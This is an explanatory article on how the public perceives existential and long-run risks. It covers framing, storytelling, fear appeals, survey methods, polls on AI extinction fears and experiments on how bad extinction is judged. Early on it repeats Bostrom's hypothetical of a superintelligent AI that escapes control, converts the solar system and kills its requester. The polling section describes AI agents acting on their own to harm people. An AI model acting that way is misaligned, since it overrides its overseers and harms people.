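# How the public understands existential and long-run risks, and how exhibitions and media frame them

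## Existential risk, framing and how changes of opinion are measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Almost everyone learns about these dangers indirectly, through films, news stories, exhibitions or lectures. Researchers ask people what they already believe about the risks and measure how much a particular film or exhibition changes those beliefs. The field is young. The Oregon Research Institute plans to use surveys and message experiments in *The End of the World*, a project running from May 2025 to April 2028 that its investigators call the first systematic study of public views on global catastrophes and extinction.

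### Which risks count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which includes a world where some people survive but can never rebuild. He distinguished these from "endurable" global risks, such as a world war with conventional weapons, which he thought humanity could survive, though they would be horrible. These milder risks, of worldwide disasters from which humanity might still recover, are now commonly called global catastrophic risks.

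The same kind of hazard can be existential in one case and not in another. Bostrom thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be, because nobody knows its climatic effects well and the survivors might lose civilisation for good. Most pandemics are at worst global catastrophes, but he feared an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of its hosts. His example of losing control of AI was a machine far cleverer than people that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

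Climate change belongs here mainly as a long-run risk, one whose main harm falls on people decades or centuries from now. Bostrom listed moderate warming among the endurable risks. A danger can be both long-run and existential, however, because the first term describes timing and the second describes severity.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then a research group at Oxford, advised that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. But "extinction risk" excludes catastrophes whose survivors can never rebuild, so pollsters who use it ask a narrower question.

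### Judging what nobody has lived through

People learn about road accidents and influenza by trial and error. But Bostrom argues that because nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster or could learn from one afterwards, there is little reason to expect human fear to match the size of the threat.

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, distinguish between learning about a danger from description and learning about it from experience. Descriptions use words, numbers and images, and can cover things that nobody will ever experience. People who learn from experience tend to play down rare events. For example, when people must choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, most of those who read the odds take the certain loss. Most of those who discover the odds by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes take the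 gamble, as if the rare large loss counted for less than it should.

Hertwig and Wulff describe something similar outside the laboratory, where South Koreans carry on with breakfast after a North Korean missile launch. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and none led to war. By the same logic, people take each year without a nuclear war as evidence that nuclear weapons are safe enough.

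Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that alarm comes mostly from fast, emotional thinking, which responds to vivid and recent events. Statistics about climate change in the distant future therefore cause little alarm, while the costs of preventing it are concrete and immediate. She suggested simulating its effects on places people know and value. She also warned that more worry about warming may reduce worry about other risks, and that worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient.

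### Framing

If people must rely on descriptions, the description they get matters a good deal. A frame is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it shapes how an audience interprets the issue. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four things a communicator can do with a frame: define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the Cold War did all four. It presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as wicked, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

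Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

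Those two wordings are logically equivalent, but most framings of catastrophic risk are not, because communicators choose different true facts to emphasize. A speaker on AI can talk about the end of humanity or about people whom AI systems harm today. Nuclear war can be described as inevitable, which leaves out any remedy, or as the outcome of choices about arsenals that governments could make differently. A curator can present climate change as the loss of a coastline or as the hope of saving it. Each version leaves something out, and Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the inclusions.

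Stressing an aspect of an issue raises its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how high it ranks among other concerns. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on the audience, who bring their own ideas. De Vreese and Lecheler's *Framing Theory* points out that scholars do not agree on a definition of framing. A reported "framing effect" may come from a few changed words or from a different selection of facts, so it is worth checking which.

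### Stories and immersion

Films and many exhibitions use narrative. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) used "transportation" to mean absorption into a story, which combines focused attention, emotion and mental images. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, people who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied. That pattern alone does not show that absorption changed their beliefs, since people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily.

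*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews several mechanisms by which absorption in a story might persuade people. Absorbed people argue back less, feel with the characters, and picture events that would otherwise stay abstract. They also generalise from the story. In one experiment, readers changed their views on why students drop out of school even though the researchers had told them the story was untypical. People tend to take away the general claim rather than the particulars, so viewers of a political drama may adopt the view of an issue that it presents without believing that its president holds office. Plausibility seems to matter more than literal truth, which is a problem for disaster films that need spectacle.

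Immersion is the degree to which a medium surrounds the senses and makes a person feel present in a scene. Specialists in virtual reality often use "immersion" only for what the equipment does and "presence" for the feeling of being there, a distinction that *Immersive Virtual Reality for Health Promotion and Primary Prevention in Psychology* sets out. Better equipment tends to strengthen presence but does not guarantee it, and a good novel can produce some presence without any equipment. According to *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality*, people in a headset know that the events are not happening but still behave as if they were.

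At the Klimahaus, a climate museum in Bremerhaven, Germany, visitors walk from a Niger desert room at 35°C into an Antarctic room at −6°C. In *Communicating 'Stories That Matter'*, Kidd and Sakinah discuss this museum and others like it. They caution that strong emotion may move visitors to act, or may overwhelm them and lead to avoidance. They also say that immersive exhibits have not yet been shown to change perspectives consistently. Green and Appel worry that people busy looking around a virtual world may lose track of the story.

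### Four things that can change

A communicator who wants to "raise awareness" might mean increasing any of four things. Knowledge is what people can correctly say about a danger, such as what a nuclear winter is. Estimated probability is how likely they think the danger is. Concern is how much it worries them. Action is what they do about it, though researchers can usually measure only what people say they intend to do.

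Concern about a risk and its perceived likelihood can change separately, even in opposite directions. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2004 survey of British cinemagoers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film in which a shutdown of Atlantic currents brings on a sudden ice age. Among the 301 people who completed both parts of the survey, average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, while their estimated likelihood of experiencing climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Both shifts are small. Lowe and colleagues suggest that viewers became more anxious but regarded the extreme events as science fiction.

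The other two outcomes were just as uneven. About 83% named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the disaster in the film, while 16% picked damage to the ozone layer, a common confusion. About 44% said they would try to do more than they already did, and 15% wanted to act but did not know enough. In discussion groups a month later, people mentioned recycling more often than any other action. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species had also risen, so part of the effect looks like general unease about the environment.

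A fall in estimated probability can be an improvement, since someone who thinks a city could freeze in a day should lower that estimate. It is better to decide beforehand which of the four measures should change, and in which direction, than to pick whichever one changed afterwards.

### Threat without a response

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. The most relevant theory here, by the communication researcher Kim Witte, centres on self-efficacy, broadly a person's belief that their own actions can make a difference. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, uses the term more narrowly for the belief that one can carry out the recommended step, and calls the belief that the step works "response efficacy". For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting saves lives but also sure that they can't quit.

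In Witte's model, people appraise a frightening message in two stages. They first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to reach them, and ignore the message if it isn't. Otherwise, they consider whether anything they could do would help. If they think so, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. If not, they try to control their fear by refusing to think about the subject, playing it down or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. The size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and their sense of efficacy determines whether they control the danger or their fear. Witte calls the point where threat starts to outweigh efficacy the critical point, beyond which a scarier message does harm.

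This is a problem for messages about existential risks, because individuals have no simple way to protect themselves from something like nuclear war. Witte placed nuclear fallout among the hazards that combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy. She also observed that risk messages often don't tell people what to do.

The theory does not fully fit existential risks. Witte developed it for health and environmental hazards, and she counted angry protest by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear. But where only governments can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the few useful things a citizen can do. Efficacy then depends partly on other people, and it could weaken if people misjudge what others think, an error called a perception gap. How fear and hope compare in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested climate messages in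 63 countries.

### How researchers measure a change

The simplest design is a single poll, which measures opinion at one moment but provides little evidence about causes. If people who have seen a climate film worry more than people who have not, the film may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it.

In a pre/post survey, people answer the same questions before and after an experience. Lowe and colleagues used this design to study a film, but without a comparison group. Their survey could therefore show change but could not separate the film's effect from that of anything else that happened in between. The first questionnaire, for example, may have prompted people to think about the subject.

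A quasi-experiment includes a comparison group, but researchers do not assign people to the groups at random. In an invented example, 40% of visitors say they are very concerned about nuclear war before seeing an exhibition on nuclear weapons, and 52% say so a week afterwards. Over the same week, the figure also rises from 40% to 47% in a comparison group who did not visit, perhaps because of a crisis in the news. Subtracting this 7-point rise from the visitors' 12-point rise leaves about 5 percentage points as the exhibition's own effect. Without the comparison group, the museum might have reported a gain of 12 points.

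Even the 5 points rest on the assumption that, without the exhibition, visitors would have changed exactly as the others did. People who choose to visit such an exhibition may follow the news more closely and react to it more strongly. Equal starting figures do not rule out this self-selection. The result could also be due to chance. If each of the four percentages came from a separate random sample of 500 people, the margin of error on the result would be nearly 9 points either way, wide enough to include no effect. Questioning the same people twice usually narrows this margin.

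In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to messages by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so the researchers can attribute later differences to the messages. However, these experiments are often less realistic. Participants may read a paragraph on a screen for pay, which is unlike watching a film at the cinema with friends.

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, in which people change their answers to fit what they guess the researchers want. To guard against these, Lowe and colleagues had their interviewers say they came from the University of East Anglia without naming its climate research centre, and placed climate change in the questionnaire among other problems such as AIDS, terrorism and poverty. They still suspected that some pledges to act were meant to please the researchers.

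Green and Appel note that most studies of stories measure their effects immediately or soon afterwards, and they expect brief interventions to have small, short-lived effects. Some effects last, and a few grow over time. But only eleven of the Norwich filmgoers came to the discussions a month later, and one of them said that the feelings fade as daily life resumes.

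## Polls on what could end humanity

Most Americans now say AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer pick it when pollsters ask what is most likely to wipe humanity out. Much of that gap comes from how pollsters ask the question.

### AI as a threat in 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September. In it, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% had little or no concern.

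Two weeks earlier, on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news site *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A further 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). News reports rounded the first three groups up to "about two thirds", though they add up to 63%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in twenty could also call the risk "moderate", and only 37% chose a higher category.

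Both polls followed a surge of news coverage after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger, so they may have measured concern at a peak. But concern was already high. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

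Each pollster asked a different question, so these figures cannot be combined into a trend. Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was practically unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

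Small changes in wording affect poll results a good deal. In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should fear technology in general as fear AI. But people agree more readily that something could potentially threaten survival than that something will end the human race, and they may not think of AI if the question doesn't mention it.

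Concern about survival can also be about how people use AI, not only about machines that escape human control. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

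### AI against other dangers

AI ranks well below several other dangers when people have to compare them. On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis, while 11% chose the bees dying out.

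Two months later, the same firm got its 53% result in a poll for Yahoo News. The number of worried Americans probably did not triple in between. Respondents could choose only three answers to the August question, so someone who thought AI fairly likely to destroy humanity could have left it out because they thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were more likely to do so.

A list also reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave respondents no list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model, checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change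 came first with 58%, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Only 9% mentioned AI.

In 2023, about 17% of Britons picked AI when YouGov let them choose up to three causes from a list. Removing the list therefore seems to cut AI's share roughly in half. The effect may be even larger, because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised the unprompted percentages, and climate change did get a higher percentage in the unprompted survey, at 58% against 38%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people either don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or think of it but worry about looking silly. They call both explanations speculative.

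The strictest poll format allows only one answer. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. Of these, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* reports a YouGov poll from the same month, which asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about each of nine threats. In that poll, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI.

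| Task | Sample | AI's share | Ahead of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the single likeliest cause | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | 4% | Nuclear war, climate change, asteroids, pandemics | Rethink Priorities |
| Name three causes without a list | 1,452 British adults, July–August 2024 | 9% | The same four, war in general, natural disasters | Elsey and Moss |
| Pick up to three from a list | 1,128 US adults, August 2025 | 16% | The same four | YouGov |
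| Say how concerned you are about AI extinction | 1,000 US adults, April 2023 | 46% | Not a ranking | 80,000 Hours |
| Say how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | 53% | Not a ranking | SmarterArticles |

The question format changes AI's percentage by a factor of ten or more, but changes its rank much less. AI ranked fifth on both American lists, behind the same four dangers, and joint fifth on the 2023 British list. When respondents were not given a list, it ranked seventh at best.

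Polls agree less on which threat ranks first. Nuclear war leads when people are given a list of threats, but climate change leads when they answer unprompted, partly because many people write "war" without saying which kind. When Elsey and Moss counted all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction together, 75% of people had named at least one, compared with 65% who named climate change or another environmental problem.

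All these rankings predate the warnings of September 2026, and AI may rank higher now. They also don't measure how likely people think each danger is, since someone who considers all eleven negligible can still pick three. Experts rank the dangers quite differently. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. It also considers climate change unlikely to cause extinction, and puts AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list of problems.

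### How likely, and how soon

Many poll questions set no deadline, so one person may be thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 17% thought it very likely and 27% somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction at some point. In a Rethink Priorities poll that same month, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The two pollsters offered different answer options, so the deadlines may not explain the whole gap between their results. But the same people answered both Rethink Priorities questions, and the share more than doubled with the longer deadline.

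Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, both above the 9% who said they did. People may have slightly overestimated how common this belief is, or some may have hidden their own fears but answered honestly about other people's. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

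Even when a poll asks for a number, the typical answer can depend on how it is calculated. An earlier American survey, cited by Elsey and Moss, asked people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that half of the answers were below that figure and half were above it.

The same set of answers can have 1% as its most common answer and 15% as its median. Suppose that 100 people reply, and 22 of them say 1%, 14 say 5%, 12 say 10%, 6 say 15%, 12 say 20%, 10 say 30%, 14 say 50% and 10 say 80%. The most common answer is 1%, but when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 15%, which makes the median 15%. The average is higher, at about 23%, because the few very high answers raise it. Because low answers cluster on one number while high answers are spread over many,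 it would be misleading to say that the typical American believes either 1% or 15%.

Average estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause are also higher than the medians. In July 2018, 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, typed in the percentage chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%, and the averages were 8%, 16% and 29%. Answers did not differ significantly between people who read that humans would "go extinct" and those who read that they would "be wiped out".

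The three medians do not fit a constant yearly risk. A constant risk that adds up to 1% over 50 years would reach about 2% over 100 years and 10% over 500. People may expect the world to become more dangerous, or they may choose a larger round number for a longer period. Since everyone answered all three questions, they may also have adjusted their answers to look sensible together.

The answer options seem to affect results more than whether the question says "extinct" or "wiped out". In 2013 Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. Only 13% did so in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own number. Randle and Eckersley had attached words to the odds, with "slight possibility" beside 2 in 10, so someone who thought extinction a slight possibility would count as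 giving it a 20% chance. The lowest available answer was 1 in 100.

Even identical questions can give very different results. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys on the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording and had more than 200 participants each, but the median answer was 1% in one and less than 0.001% in the other.

Most people have little practice with probabilities this small. In the 2018 survey, 34% answered 0% for the next 50 years and 19% answered 1%, while only about 5% gave anything in between. For many people, 1% is probably the lowest figure above zero that they consider, and it just means "very unlikely". Someone who accepts Ord's view of asteroids but has forgotten his figure might well answer 1%, which is ten thousand times his estimate. That answer looks the same as one from a person who has thought hard and means one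 in a hundred. Some of those who answer 50% may only mean that they have no idea.

Respondents to the 2018 survey nevertheless reported a median confidence of 80 out of 100 in their 50-year estimates. Without prompting, 49 of them commented that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Perhaps respondents were confident that extinction was unlikely, rather than confident in the number they had typed.

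These answers are still useful for comparing groups, or for tracking opinion over time, provided the question stays the same. They are much less useful as forecasts, and it would be a mistake to treat a public median of 15% and an expert's estimate as results of the same kind of calculation.

### Politics, age, sex and country

In 2026, American Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, according to Anadolu Agency. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap. In its survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, though the question was not specifically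 about extinction.

By contrast, when polls make people choose between dangers, Republicans have picked AI more often than Democrats. In YouGov's list of August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked it. That difference could be due to chance, since the sample included only 286 Republicans. But Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in 2023, when an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction. In Britain, Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI most often.

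Climate change may explain this. In the August 2025 list, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans picked it, which left Republicans more room to pick other dangers. Elsey and Moss suggest the same explanation for Reform voters, and propose testing it by asking people to rate every danger separately. In YouGov's 2023 ratings, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI, which fits this explanation. Democrats and Republicans picked nuclear war from the August 2025 list at nearly the same rate, 56% and 55%.

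Young Americans were more likely to pick AI from the YouGov list, with 21% of those under 30 choosing it compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Young Americans also chose climate change more often (49% against 26%), but pandemics less often (20% against 31%). Age also seems to matter for how probable people think extinction from AI is. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, older people were less likely to think there was any chance of it.

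Men and women differ more over other dangers than over AI. In August 2025, 16% of men and 17% of women picked AI, while 27% of men and 17% of women picked an asteroid. In Britain, men were more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons and less likely to mention climate change. They may also have mentioned AI slightly more often, but Elsey and Moss could not rule out that there was no difference.

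Comparisons between countries are less reliable. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these risks, asked people to name three causes without giving them a list, about 7% of Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. The British figure was 9%, but that survey had a much larger sample and different weighting, so the order of the three countries may mean nothing. Surveys that offered a list had nearly identical results in Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2025, with 55% choosing nuclear war in both and 17% and 16% choosing AI.

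More recent British polling is about AI in general. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom on 16–22 April 2026, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, while 24% agreed that it was positive for humanity. People who are afraid of AI may fear losing a job or being deceived, so the 41% is not comparable with the American figures on extinction.

### Everyday worries and government priorities

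People can agree that AI might end humanity but seldom think about it. In April 2023, 46% of YouGov respondents said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

Rethink Priorities had chosen the question because "concerned" is ambiguous and can describe how likely people think an outcome is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall worried more. This expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did, possibly because job losses are easier to picture than extinction.

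These figures date from 2023, and everyday anxiety may well have grown. Still, more immediate harms remain prominent in the 2026 polls. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that, in a six-day survey that ended on 9 June, 53% of Americans worried about AI putting a job in their household at risk. In the 2026 YouGov survey where 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy.

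Most Americans want the government to act on AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People rated each goal separately and could call all of them important, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first.

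Quinnipiac University Poll asked a more demanding question and found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support for a halt depends on the alternatives offered. Anadolu Agency reports that 48% in the *Politico* poll wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices in the same month, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing might therefore accept something milder.

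The way a pollster describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked 805 Americans about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities ran a poll that left out that description and offered more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm.

People's estimates of extinction risk only weakly predict how much they want governments to do about it. In the 2018 Mechanical Turk survey, people rated the government's current effort to prevent human extinction at a median of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and thought it should be 6.2, though many would probably want more effort on schools or hospitals too. Those who thought extinction more likely wanted only slightly more priority for preventing it. The correlation was about 0.18, so their estimates accounted for roughly 3% of the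 variation in how much priority they wanted. Some of the remaining variation may depend on how bad people think extinction would be, which psychologists have tested in separate experiments.

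## Experiments on how bad people think human extinction would be

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but only a minority think it would be much worse than a disaster that killed most but not all people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied these judgements in about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, and found that a few extra sentences about the future reversed the majority view.

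### Parfit's three outcomes

The experiments adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before and asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99% dead, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

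His reason was that humanity may have a very long time left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors and their descendants could still live out the rest of that history.

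Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, most of which would lie in the future. The other group cares little about that sum but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, and could expect the highest achievements in these to come in later centuries.

Ranking the outcomes reveals little about these views, because people can agree on the order but disagree about how much worse each outcome is than the last. Suppose someone measures badness only by the percentage of people killed, and compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead. These score 0, 80 and 100, so the first step adds 80 points and the second adds 20. Someone else adds a penalty to extinction for the loss of humanity's future. With a penalty of 10 points, the second step adds 30, which is still less than the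 first. The second step is larger only if the penalty exceeds 60 points. The ranking is the same in all these cases.

The answer also depends on whether a person expects the survivors to recover. Someone who gives them only an even chance should add half of the penalty for losing the future to the 80% outcome. Both steps then grow by the same amount, so the step to extinction stays smaller however much that person values the future.

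Schubert and colleagues lowered the death toll in Parfit's scenario from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They also replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations. They did not specify the kind of catastrophe.

### What changed people's answers

In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. The average answer on whether it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

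The main experiments involved 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. Each person read one version of the three outcomes and ranked them. Those who gave the expected ranking then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness". The researchers described people who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The table shows these people as a share of those who answered that question.

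| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people (control) | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

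In the control version, large majorities thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was bigger than the step from 80% dead to extinction, as Parfit had expected most people would.

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people were thinking mainly about the victims. They chose zebras because people probably feel less for an individual zebra than for a person, and because losing the species would hardly affect human life. The higher figures fit that explanation and show that many people can see extinction as a special kind of loss. But zebras may also differ from people because conservation campaigns have taught the public to think of wild animals as species.

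The sterilisation version is still about humans, but nobody is killed. If concern about violent death explained the whole result, nearly everyone should have switched, but more than half of the British participants did not. In the American sample, the rise from 19% to 29% could be due to chance.

Participants given the reminder were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. They could have worked this out themselves, so the rise suggests that many people in the control group had not thought about it. But about half of the British group and most of the American group still thought the step to 80% dead was bigger than the step from there to extinction, so neglect of the future is not a complete explanation either.

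In the utopian version, humanity would reach a very long future without war, crime or sadness even after losing 80% of its people, while extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Together these additions had a large effect, but the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The results suggest that most people give the future a lot of weight once they are sure it will be good.

Some of these shifts may be demand effects. Asking people to "please remember" the long term strongly hints at the answer the researchers have in mind. In a talk about the results, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) said that the utopian text had "hammered home" the contrast and that a weaker version might have persuaded fewer people.

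The researchers also dropped everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, which removed 17% of the British control group and 22% of those who read the reminder, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. A harsh check is to count everyone dropped from the control group as finding extinction uniquely bad, and everyone dropped from the other groups as not finding it so. The British control figure then rises to 37%, and the other four are between 38% and 67%. Only the utopian version is still clearly above the control. Among the Oxford students, a third of the control group gave an unexpected ranking, and some of them may have thought extinction better than survival in a ruined world.

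By contrast, among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who compared the steps in the control version found extinction uniquely bad, without any reminder. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to take up such work. Involvement in the cause may also have led people to the judgement, since the researchers recruited these participants through a newsletter and social media groups where Parfit's argument is well known.

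### Neglect, doubt or a different ethical view

A reminder should be enough to make people who neglect the future see extinction as worse, but people who doubt that the future will be good need reasons for optimism. In the preliminary survey, Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, rating it 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant no change. Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Schubert thought pessimism would be easier to change than a deep moral conviction because it is partly a belief about facts.

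Some people may hold such a conviction, however, and it is a serious ethical position. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it does not harm people who are never born, because they never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, the step to 80% dead is bigger than the step from 80% to 100% because it kills four times as many people. Someone can reason this way after considering the future, and may still want governments to spend heavily on preventing extinction because it would kill billions.

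The best-known objection comes from Parfit, who pointed out that large policies affect who will be born. Suppose a country uses up its resources and leaves people poor two centuries later. Under a thriftier policy, different couples would have met and different people would have been born. If the poor people's lives are still worth living, the wasteful policy was worse for none of them, yet most of us think something was wrong with it. Parfit concluded that person-affecting principles could not explain what was wrong, but admitted he had not found a satisfactory replacement.

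He later partly changed his mind. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, explain that in his last papers he defended a wider person-affecting view, on which giving someone a good life benefits them even though never existing would not have harmed them. That view counts the lives that extinction would prevent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, also rejects neutrality and considers creating someone with a wonderful life a significant thing to do for them. Other philosophers, such as Johann Frick, have tried to defend neutrality, and the dispute is not settled.

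A person can also care a great deal about the future and still think extinction would be a smaller loss than the catastrophe before it. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a nuclear war after which humanity survives for millions of years in a permanently broken world, with lives barely worth living. If the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship, matter most, then the war has already destroyed them and humanity's later extinction would be the smaller loss.

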